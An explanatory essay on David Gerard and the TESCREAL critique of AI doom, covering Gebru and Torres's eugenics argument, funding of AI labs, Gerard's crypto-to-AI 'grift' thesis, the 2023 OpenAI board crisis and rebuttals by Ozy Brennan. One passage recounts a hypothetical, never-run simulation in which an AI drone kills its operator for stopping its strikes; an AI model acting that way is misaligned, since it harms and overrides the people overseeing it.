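# David Gerard and the TESCREAL critique of AI doom

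## What TESCREAL means and how Gebru and Torres argue for it

David Gerard is an Australian-born journalist in London who writes about cryptocurrency and runs *Pivot to AI*, a blog sceptical of artificial intelligence. He has long criticised the community around the website LessWrong, many of whose members fear that advanced AI will kill everyone. TESCREAL is an acronym for that community and six related movements, which Gerard also connects in his own work.

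TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term in 2023 and call the seven movements a "bundle", a grouping that some critics dispute. They argue that the movements share origins, members and aims, and that they descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that these ideas are a main reason companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as humans across most intellectual work.

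### The seven movements

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lives and abilities far beyond present limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to Gebru and Torres's work. An organised movement followed in the late 1980s, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make the movement more respectable in universities.

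Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 around the idea of "extropy", an imagined opposite of entropy in which intelligence, order and vitality grow without limit and free markets rather than governments are in charge. The institute closed in 2006. Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a point at which technological change outruns human understanding, usually because an AI learns to improve itself and each version builds a better one. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicted the Singularity for 2045.

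Cosmism goes further still. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked forward to humans merging with machines, uploading their minds and eventually engineering space and time. Cosmism has roots in late nineteenth-century Russian thought, but Gebru and Torres mean Goertzel's version.

Rationalism here means the outlook of the community that grew up around LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better, mainly by learning probability theory and spotting their own biases. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It became organised in Oxford in 2011, when the Centre for Effective Altruism formed around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The movement first focused on global poverty.

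Longtermism came out of EA, and the word dates from 2017. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes MacAskill's definition of it as the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority ...". In 2019 Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued for a stronger version, in which one may often evaluate an action while ignoring its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

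### From an abbreviation to a paper

The acronym began as a way to save space. Gebru had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google fired her in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She approached Torres, who had been a longtermist until about 2019, about writing on eugenic thinking in the AGI movement. In a public conversation hosted by Truthdig in July 2023, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they said the draft kept slowing down because they had to list the affiliations of each influential person they named. Bostrom alone was affiliated with most of the seven movements. Torres proposed using the movements' initials, in roughly the order the movements appeared.

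Gebru was making the underlying argument in public before the acronym caught on. In a talk at Stanford on 15 February 2023, she traced AGI to first-wave eugenics and said that both came with talk of utopia and apocalypse, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023). Torres set out the acronym in a social media thread in March 2023, and at greater length that June in a Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in April 2024.

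### Descent from eugenics

Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human "stock". First-wave eugenicists pursued it by encouraging people they considered fit to have more children and trying to stop others from having any. California forcibly sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979. Any change in the population would have taken many generations. The second wave followed the arrival of genetic engineering, which raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation, and its supporters say that individuals, not the state, should choose.

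Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. He promoted transhumanism in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. At the Truthdig event, Torres described transhumanism as the more ambitious project. If selective breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, people could go further and try to make something better than human. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are in Torres's view variants of transhumanism, and transhumanists went on to found or shape the other movements in the bundle, so the whole bundle traces back to eugenics.

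Gebru and Torres also claim that the racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people that motivated the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Torres had assembled much of the evidence in a January 2023 Truthdig article, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The most notorious item is a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023 and called the slur repulsive, but he left it to others to say whether genes play any part in group differences.

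Torres puts more weight on what came afterwards. In 2002 Bostrom published a paper on "existential risks", dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children than their gifted peers. He repeated the point about IQ and fertility in a 2017 chapter with Anders Sandberg. In another chapter, Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein. The Centre for Effective Altruism also tested a scoring system on members of its community. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a person with an IQ of 100 would lose points, because points accrued only above 120, and that people lost points for working on poverty or climate change.

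Torres quotes the transhumanists' answer from the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote. It condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and rejects their assumptions about race and class. Torres thinks the examples show that this disavowal has not taken hold. They do show that several prominent people are preoccupied with inherited intelligence, but a collection of quotations cannot establish how common this is among the many thousands who have read LessWrong or given money through EA.

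### Shared people and shared hopes

Gebru and Torres also point to the number of people who belong to several of the movements, and their paper includes a table of affiliations. In a simplified data set that Globaia published following that table, five of the eighteen leading figures appear under more than one of the seven movements. Bostrom appears under four (transhumanism, Extropianism, EA and longtermism), Yudkowsky under three (Extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism), and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. Goertzel is the only figure listed under cosmism, though Globaia notes that he also took part in Extropianism.

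The movements also had institutional ties. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Gebru says that members of the different movements attend the same conferences. In the June 2023 essay, Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, where towns have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders.

It is less clear who counts as a "TESCREAList". Torres first uses the word in that essay for someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later for anyone with a link to more than one of the movements. The difference matters for people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Torres includes, because it is much easier to show that he has links to two of these movements than that he believes in five.

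Torres gives further reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one, mainly that they share a vision of the future in which advanced technology brings abundance and immortality, and a "posthuman" civilisation of trillions spreads among the stars. Torres reads this as a religion for atheists, with a heaven that people build for themselves, the resurrection of frozen bodies, and AGI in the role of God. Members also tend to believe that they are saving the world, and Torres thinks this leads them to treat lesser problems, including racism, as distractions.

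A habit of calculation runs through all this. Gebru thinks that maximising some quantity of value is common to the whole bundle, though Torres adds that one can be a transhumanist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. The numbers get very large. Bostrom, in a passage that Torres quotes, supposes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, and asks what it would be worth to cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Multiplying the three figures gives

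10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives in expectation.

Bostrom's own wording gives a smaller total, a hundred billion times a billion, or 10^20, but the point is the same. The 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty are a tiny fraction of either number. Torres worries that someone who takes this calculation seriously could justify almost any harm to living people as necessary to protect the future.

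### From the bundle to the race for AGI

People who believe in this future see AGI as the shortest way to reach it. Gebru and Torres argue that this belief helped to create the AGI companies. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and Goertzel's stated aim was a "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, went on to co-found DeepMind in 2010.

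The money came from some of the same circles. According to Globaia's account of the paper, the investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, approached Thiel at his mansion after the institute's 2010 summit and persuaded him to invest. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of rationalist causes, also backed DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with EA, gave it $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader who was then EA's most famous donor.

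This establishes that people close to the seven movements paid for much of the early work, but not whether the ideas or the prospect of profit motivated them. On that question, Gebru and Torres rely on what founders and funders have written about their aims. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want to make money but calls the ideology "no less integral". Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many engineers have never heard of cosmism. As Jaiswal reports, their thesis is about the ideas that drive the AGI race, and people can work on AGI without knowing how close they are to those ideas.

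### Why pessimists and accelerationists end up together

The TESCREAL label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AGI development halted, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation and for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. According to Torres, they want much the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Accelerationists think it unlikely, so for them delay mostly postpones the benefits. Adherents of AI doom, the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity, put the probability much higher. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and in 2023 he endorsed military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Torres places the Future of Life Institute, which asked that year for a six-month pause in training the largest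 models, somewhere between the two camps.

On this account, even the fear of extinction is partly a fear of losing utopia. The deaths of eight billion people would be terrible, but a longtermist would count the trillions who would never exist as the greater loss. Torres's best evidence is Yudkowsky's reply when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

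Gebru uses Musk as an example. Musk warned of catastrophe after Google bought DeepMind, then helped to found OpenAI. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and founded his own AI company, xAI, within months. Gebru finds this consistent, though many people found it hypocritical, because in her view Musk predicts apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, restates the general claim that fear of the apocalypse has spurred members of the bundle to try to build AGI first. This claim fits Musk better than it fits Yudkowsky.

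Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, both came to warn of extinction, though Gebru says neither had belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She attributes the change to their contacts, since Bengio had talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and a student of Hinton's had co-founded OpenAI. She may be right, but we cannot tell from a conversation with Tegmark whether Bengio adopted a worldview or was convinced by an argument.

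*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of predictions about AI from outside the TESCREAL literature, offers some support for the argument. It finds that experts who expect AGI soon openly disagree about whether it will be good or bad, but share assumptions about technological progress and the direction of history. It traces many of these assumptions to singularitarianism. The experts share a theory of how technology develops, which someone could accept without accepting anything about eugenics.

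### The harms, and what to build instead

Gebru and Torres attribute four kinds of harm to the pursuit of AGI. The most technical concerns testing. An engineer who builds a bridge or a translation program knows what it is for and can work out how it might fail. A system meant to do anything in any circumstances has no specification to test against, and the builders of AGI do not agree on its definition. Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for summarising academic papers, solving mathematical problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

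General systems also use a lot of energy and data, and the environmental damage harms poor people most. The datasets are so big that their makers may not know what is in them. LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images for training image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Investors walked away from Lesan AI, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages, because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages.

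The remaining two harms concern accountability. Gebru and Torres argue that when companies describe a program as thinking or nearly conscious, they draw attention away from their own decisions and from the workers behind the product. Those workers included Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of existential risk lets a company present itself as a guardian of humanity while it releases unsafe products and gathers power. In their view, the doom argument does harm because it makes the builders of AGI look like the people best placed to protect everyone from it.

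Gebru and Torres base their recommendation on the problem of testing. They urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" and to stop trying to build an all-knowing system. Detecting a crop disease or translating a particular language would qualify. Gebru had asked for "well-scoped, well-defined systems" at Stanford a year before the paper came out. The case for such systems does not depend on the paper's history of Galton, Huxley and the Extropians.

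## How Gerard connects the movements, and where he uses the label

Gerard came to these movements through LessWrong and Bitcoin, more than a decade before anyone had a collective name for them. He joined LessWrong in October 2010 and wrote over three thousand comments there in the next few years, most of them earnest and polite, according to *Reliable Sources*, a hostile 2024 profile by TracingWoodgrains. He published his first attack on Bitcoin in June 2011. The two subjects overlapped in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and Gerard had to explain to his readers why its leaders cared so much about rogue AI.

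Gerard first tried to connect the movements in a social media thread. He starts by accepting that some charities do more good than others and that people in rich countries should probably give more than they do. In his account, effective altruists then rank every charity in the world on one numerical scale and conclude that preventing hostile AI is the best use of money for humanity. They have a charity for exactly that purpose, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Gerard likes to say that the Make-A-Wish Foundation is a more efficient use of money than MIRI, though he gives no calculation.

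### People and money

In *Ineffective altruism* (February 2023), Gerard connected the movements mainly through people who belong to more than one. Yudkowsky connects LessWrong to MIRI, which he runs. Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister company Alameda Research, were active in the rationalist subculture, as were many people around Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin, had been MIRI's largest individual donor in recent years, and Peter Thiel had supplied much of MIRI's money until 2016. Gerard found all this "annoyingly on-topic" for a blog about cryptocurrency.

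FTX also gave money to the movements. Gerard picks two recipients from a list Torres had posted. One is Lightcone Infrastructure, which hosts LessWrong and writes its forum software. Lightcone describes this work as helping humanity through a critical century. The other is pronatalism, a movement to raise birth rates in rich countries, which Gerard says is full of eugenicists. He also accuses EA of tolerating scientific racists as long as they have money or are old friends from the mailing lists, but he does not argue, as Gebru and Torres do, that the movements descend from eugenics.

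Gerard describes FTX's relationship with EA as affinity fraud, in which a swindler exploits people who trust him as one of their own. Bankman-Fried and Ellison promoted cryptocurrency, and FTX in particular, to effective altruists, and many EA programmes lost their funding overnight when the exchange failed. Elsewhere, Gerard calls the pair true believers in AI doom. Both descriptions can be true, since a sincere member of a group can still cheat the others, but they don't establish how much Bankman-Fried's beliefs had to do with the fraud.

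The best evidence connecting the beliefs to the business is the Protect Our Future PAC, the main public vehicle for Bankman-Fried's political donations. Its stated aims were preventing pandemics and protecting the long-term future, but according to Gerard, it spent its money trying to get pro-cryptocurrency candidates into safe Democratic seats. He credits the Effective Altruism Forum with looking into this, as an example of the movement being "occasionally capable of introspection".

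Gerard returned to funding that June in *Crypto collapse?* (Castor and Gerard, 2023), a post written with Amy Castor, another journalist who covers cryptocurrency. The post discusses the "Statement on AI Risk", a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, which promoted the statement, got about 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By Castor and Gerard's account, Altman had largely funded Moskovitz's other company, Asana, and also promoted the statement. They conclude that a small group of tech funders wanted the public to worry about science fiction rather than the damage their own businesses were doing.

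The funding shows who could afford to publicise the statement, but explains much less about who signed it. The signatories included well-known AI researchers and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Castor and Gerard mock for later saying that he had meant something more sensible. Castor and Gerard give no sign that Moskovitz's money influenced Schneier. They also call the center's staff Yudkowsky's "acolytes", but offer little evidence for this beyond the funding.

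### Robots, basilisks and simulated people

Castor and Gerard say that every AI doom scenario comes straight from science fiction, usually from stories in which robots stand in for rebelling slaves. They trace these stories back to the play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920) and arguably to *Frankenstein* (1818). They grant that an AI takeover is "not impossible", but say that the technology of 2023 was nowhere near it.

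A good example came from a conference in late May, where a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because he kept stopping it from destroying targets. The simulation was a thought experiment that nobody had run, but newspapers and websites reported the story enthusiastically at the start of June, and Yudkowsky took it as the sort of thing he had warned about. Castor and Gerard blame Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that March for preparing journalists to believe it. The episode shows how easily journalists can mistake a familiar plot for news, but it doesn't settle whether a real system might behave that way.

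Roko's basilisk is Gerard's favourite example of where these ideas can lead. A LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known about it and failed to help bring it into existence. Since most of them would be dead, it would torture simulations of them. Yudkowsky deleted the post. In Gerard's version, people who gave enough money escape punishment. The threat works only on someone who already accepts several unusual premises, for instance that you should care about a simulated copy of yourself as much as you care about yourself. Gerard wrote most of the article on the basilisk at RationalWiki, a website that mocks pseudoscience and fringe beliefs, and he says it sets out everything a person must believe for the idea to make sense.

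The basilisk is a convenient example because it combines superintelligence, simulated minds and the duty to donate, but it is less useful as a guide to what rationalists believe. TracingWoodgrains says that most of LessWrong treated it as a curiosity and moved on, while Gerard predicted soon after the incident that every history of the site would include it. He then did a lot to make that prediction come true. On the forum awful.systems, Gerard describes himself as "the guy who got Elon and Grimes to hook up", apparently because Musk and the musician Grimes met over a joke about the basilisk.

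Gerard's other recurring example is his claim that longtermists care more about 10^54 hypothetical people, running as software on future computers, than about people suffering now. In the 2022 thread he also says that the "AI cultists" and the longtermists are the same people. That is close to the bundle claim, and it is too simple, because someone can give great weight to future generations without expecting them to live in computers or thinking that AI is the main threat to them.

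### "The same grift"

Gerard is more interested in the people selling AGI than in the people trying to build it, who are the focus of Gebru and Torres. He and Castor opened their June 2023 post by saying that AI was the same grift as cryptocurrency, often run by the same people.

Part of Castor and Gerard's evidence is that investors moved from cryptocurrency to AI. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had published and then deleted a glowing profile of Bankman-Fried, was now promoting AI on its home page. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investor, had widened its remit to include AI. Altman had a cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, which scanned people's eyeballs. *Pivot to AI*, their follow-up that September, reported that venture capitalists had put more than $40 billion into AI startups in the first half of the year, even though their total investment in startups had halved.

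Hardware also moved from crypto to AI. Ethereum's miners earned money by running calculations on graphics cards until September 2022, when the network changed how it verified transactions. This left them with a glut of processors that could also do AI calculations. Hive Blockchain, a mining company in Vancouver, turned to AI and renamed itself Hive Digital Technologies. Castor and Gerard compare this to the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea, whose shares nearly quintupled in 2017 when it renamed itself Long Blockchain.

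Castor and Gerard see AI doom as a form of advertising. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might threaten the human race and suggested licensing the large providers, which would have included OpenAI. Around the same time he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if he disliked its regulations. Castor and Gerard think that European regulators were addressing the real problems and that Altman preferred imaginary ones. Gebru and Torres say something similar about companies that present themselves as guardians of humanity, but Castor and Gerard emphasise labour more. They think the investors' real purpose is to treat workers badly. They cite the managers of an American eating disorders helpline, who replaced its staff with a chatbot four days after the staff unionised. The chatbot gave harmful advice, and the helpline had to withdraw it.

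The comparison with cryptocurrency explains the hype around AI well, but not the product. Castor and Gerard say that the technology "is interesting and does things", and in September they reported that some programmers found GitHub's coding assistant useful. They also note that cryptocurrency investors could sell tokens to the public, whereas they could see no obvious way for AI investors to cash out except by finding "a greater fool". Shared investors and second-hand graphics cards are signs of a bubble, but bubbles can form around technology that works, as happened with railways.

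### The OpenAI board

OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday afternoon in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. While events were still unfolding, Castor and Gerard used these connections to explain the firing in *Pivot to AI*. They suspected that the true believers had thrown him out for not believing enough, and called a "boardroom coup by the rationalist cultists" quite plausible.

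They reached this conclusion by considering each board member in turn. They said that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, cared about AI safety in the way Yudkowsky did, and that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were effective altruists, "part of the same cult". Adam D'Angelo did not seem to them to be an AI doomer, so they presumed Sutskever had persuaded him. They also supposed that Altman had been promising more than OpenAI could deliver because progress on its models was slowing, a judgement that later models have made out of date.

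In a statement that weekend, reported in The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, the board stood by its decision and cited Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency. Castor and Gerard's answer is that rationalists habitually call people who reject their ideas liars. This turns the board's stated reason into more evidence for the cult, and it is hard to see what the board could have said that would have counted against the theory. Castor and Gerard also quote an OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, who told employees that the decision was not a response to anything about safety.

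A second post a few days later gives a milder and more convincing account. Castor and Gerard draw on interviews in *The Atlantic* to describe OpenAI as split between people who feared what AI might do and people who wanted to release products faster. Sutskever had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's second interim chief executive, put the chance of AI doom at between 5% and 50% and had a cameo in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

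But about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the firing. Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, whom Castor and Gerard had just called a Yudkowsky believer, also signed. Their signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a doomsday cult had removed Altman because he wasn't devout enough. By 22 November Altman had his job back.

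Castor and Gerard also changed how they described Altman. In June they called his fear of AI "entirely vaporware", the term for software that a company advertises but never produces. In November they called him a doomer who was "just not as much" of one as the others, and they did not explain the change.

### Who named effective altruism, and who runs it

Gerard repeatedly says that Yudkowsky named effective altruism, which is partly right. TracingWoodgrains, a critic of Gerard, agrees that Yudkowsky was the first to use the term, but adds that Yudkowsky shrugs off the idea that he coined it. Using a phrase first is also different from naming a movement, and EA became organised around MacAskill and Ord in Oxford. In the first OpenAI post, Castor and Gerard go further and say, without citing a source, that Yudkowsky chose the name on the assumption that the most effective altruism was to give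 him money.

Gerard's claim that the rationalists took over EA is weaker, and he tells the story in two ways. In the 2022 thread, the "AI cultists" gather the other groups into EA, so they are there from the start. In February 2023 he begins with the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" argued that we should help distant strangers as we would help people nearby. In this version, charities inspired by Singer came together in the early 2010s, and the rationalists "more or less" took over the result. TracingWoodgrains describes the rationalists as early and enthusiastic participants, though not founders. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* says the two groups overlap heavily. Early participants can gain influence, but to show a takeover Gerard would need to say who ran the main organisations or where the money went, before and after. He says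 only that the AI wing does much of the organisational work.

Still, he makes distinctions that the acronym obscures. In 2022 he wrote that EA is "three or four movements in a trenchcoat", some of which do good. He thought effective altruists were "desperately sincere" and said that more good things probably happened because of them. He advised them to get rid of the AI wing and hoped that FTX's collapse would give them the chance. In 2023 he wrote that Bankman-Fried had cheated EA's hard-working members as badly as any of FTX's creditors. He was harsher about the leaders, noting that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had reviewed allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices as early as 2018 and taken no action.

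Gerard and Castor call Yudkowsky's ideas dumb and say that he has no relevant qualifications, but they insist that he is not a charlatan and means every word he says. "This may be scarier", they add. They consider him responsible for AI doom, but their claim about grift is about other people, who make money from a fear that he sincerely holds.

Castor and Gerard blurred these distinctions when they wrote about the OpenAI affair. They put Toner and McCauley in the cult simply because both were effective altruists, which treated the several movements as one.

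### A similar grouping without the word

Gerard does not use the word TESCREAL in any of these posts. No dated use by him appears in the titles and teasers of his posts tagged "effective altruism", his 2025 forum comments, or the published summaries of his 2024 and 2026 interviews with the podcaster Stilgherrian. There are therefore no grounds for saying that he adopted the label or helped to spread it. Other writers on Bankman-Fried did adopt it. Morris uses it in the title of *What is TESCREALism?* and credits Torres as a major influence on his thinking.

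Gerard was reading Torres. His February 2023 post, which calls Torres a "recovering ex-EA", came out a month before Torres's thread on the acronym. His June post with Castor links to a tweet about an AI safety workshop where somebody had suggested, apparently as a joke, mailing bombs to OpenAI and DeepMind. The tweet came from @xriskology, which *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch*, from Tech Won't Save Us, lists as Torres's account. TracingWoodgrains found that Gerard had earlier deleted Torres's Wikipedia page and removed a mention of Torres elsewhere as "spam promotion".

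Gerard's own groupings predate the TESCREAL label and have different members. In 2016 he copyedited *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by his friend Elizabeth Sandifer whose three main subjects are Yudkowsky, Mencius Moldbug and Nick Land (Eruditorum Press, 2016). Moldbug is the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, who founded neoreaction, a movement that wants to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy. Land is a philosopher associated with the movement. In a 2025 comment on the technology behind the social network Bluesky, Gerard complained of "rationalists, coiners [cryptocurrency enthusiasts], neoreactionaries and transphobes". When someone on the same forum asked why rationalists like cryptocurrency, Gerard answered that both come from the "Californian Ideology", a 1990s name for Silicon Valley's mixture of hippie culture and free-market economics.

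Rationalists appear in all of these groupings, and effective altruists and longtermists appear in much of what he wrote after FTX. He occasionally mentions transhumanism, as when he and Castor list Altman's interest in young people's blood and preserved brains. Cosmism and Extropianism play no part in his argument. Cryptocurrency and neoreaction, which are not in the acronym, are central to it.

### The dispute over his wiki editing

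Gerard had also connected some of these groups as an editor of online encyclopedias. He has been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004 and has made more than 200,000 edits there and about 30,000 on RationalWiki. TracingWoodgrains, a blogger with friends among rationalists and effective altruists, argues that Gerard used this position to damage the rationalists' reputation. The blogger admits to having strong opinions on the matter and not being a disinterested observer. Gerard declined to comment, saying he could not see it as a productive use of his time.

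The main charge, made by TracingWoodgrains, is that from 2014 Gerard edited Wikipedia's article on LessWrong to strengthen LessWrong's association with Roko's basilisk, create one with neoreaction, and remove anything favourable. Wikipedia does not let editors cite their own research. But Gerard had directed Sandifer to sources for her book, and he cited an essay that a friend of hers wrote about it. He also questioned and eventually removed a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong's members called themselves neoreactionaries.

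The other charge concerns Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the most popular rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky. Gerard sent the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz a lot of material for a critical article about Alexander, published in February 2021, and boasted that he could see traces of the material in it. Meanwhile, he edited Alexander's Wikipedia page, removing favourable coverage and repeatedly adding a paper that Alexander had published under the full name he was trying to keep private. Other editors eventually voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander.

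The article is strongest on the edits and the ban, which are on public record. Its account of Gerard's motives, as someone who loved LessWrong and the old internet and felt rejected by them, is compelling but mostly guesswork. TracingWoodgrains is also guessing when he suggests that a German newspaper got the link with neoreaction from one of Gerard's articles, since the newspaper's editors told him they could no longer reconstruct how the piece was written. Nobody has measured how much any of this changed public opinion of rationalists.

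When TracingWoodgrains posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, most replies were admiring. One commenter said it fitted his own limited experience of Gerard as an editor, and wondered how Wikipedia's many rules had failed to stop him. Another thought the article understated the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction. This commenter wrote that, whatever had been true in the past, the link was now visible offline, and cited a party Yarvin had recently held after Manifest, a conference popular with rationalists.

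## Whether the seven movements form one group

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) disputes the bundle claim from inside the bundle. Brennan is a rationalist, and *Asterisk*, the magazine that published the essay, has ties to effective altruism. The essay starts by granting Torres a good deal. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to determine how it turns out, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice mainly that both parties believe in voting and in the right to criticise the government, and would need a term like "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels.

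Brennan complains that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who joins in, and writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven views holds the other six. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies.

### A family dispute

Torres replies that movements can fight this bitterly and still belong to one group. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult", while Yudkowsky, who said that only law could prevent extinction, put some of the blame on the accelerationists. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres said that family disputes can be vicious, but that the two camps "share most everything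 else". On this view they disagree about timing, since many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is.

Brennan told Religion News Service that the disagreement goes much deeper. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many safety advocates think it could kill everyone, or turn the asteroid belt into a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) where people live as immortal superbeings. This contrast fits poorly with Brennan's earlier essay, in which both men expected the future to get very strange very quickly. Brennan also conceded that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so similar: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran."

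Torres and Brennan also disagree about whether transhumanists want humanity to go extinct. Torres says they do, and Brennan answers that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as survival. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, not as the species *Homo sapiens*. If everyone became software, Bostrom could say that humanity had survived, while Torres could say that it had died out. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres has identified a real commitment, but "pro-extinction" is a misleading name for people who expect to live through the change.

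### Thought experiments and the 10^54 figure

Brennan also accuses Torres of mistaking thought experiments for plans. Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than letting more people than there are atoms in the universe each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of such cases. Philosophers ask whether you should save one child or ten embryos from a fire because they want to find out where our principles and intuitions conflict, and most of them live like everybody else.

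Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of their conclusions, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. Many of them talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point, but nobody has a good principle for choosing that point. Brennan's evidence that they do stop is mostly about institutions. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, tells people not to take harmful jobs, and Open Philanthropy divides its money between people alive now and people in the future.

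The most quoted of these arguments, in Bostrom's 2013 paper, begins with a modest case. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there is room for 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, then saves 10^8 lives in expectation, which is a hundred times a million, as Bostrom says.

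He then supposes that future minds will run on computers. His lower bound for this case is 10^54 "human-brain-emulation subjective life-years", meaning years of experience for simulated human brains. At a century per life, that makes 10^52 lives. With Bostrom's 1% chance that the estimate is right and his 10^-20 cut in existential risk, the sum becomes:

10^54 life-years × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^32 life-years, or 10^30 lives.

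His stated total of 10^20 lives is therefore too small by a factor of ten billion, a mistake that hurts his own case.

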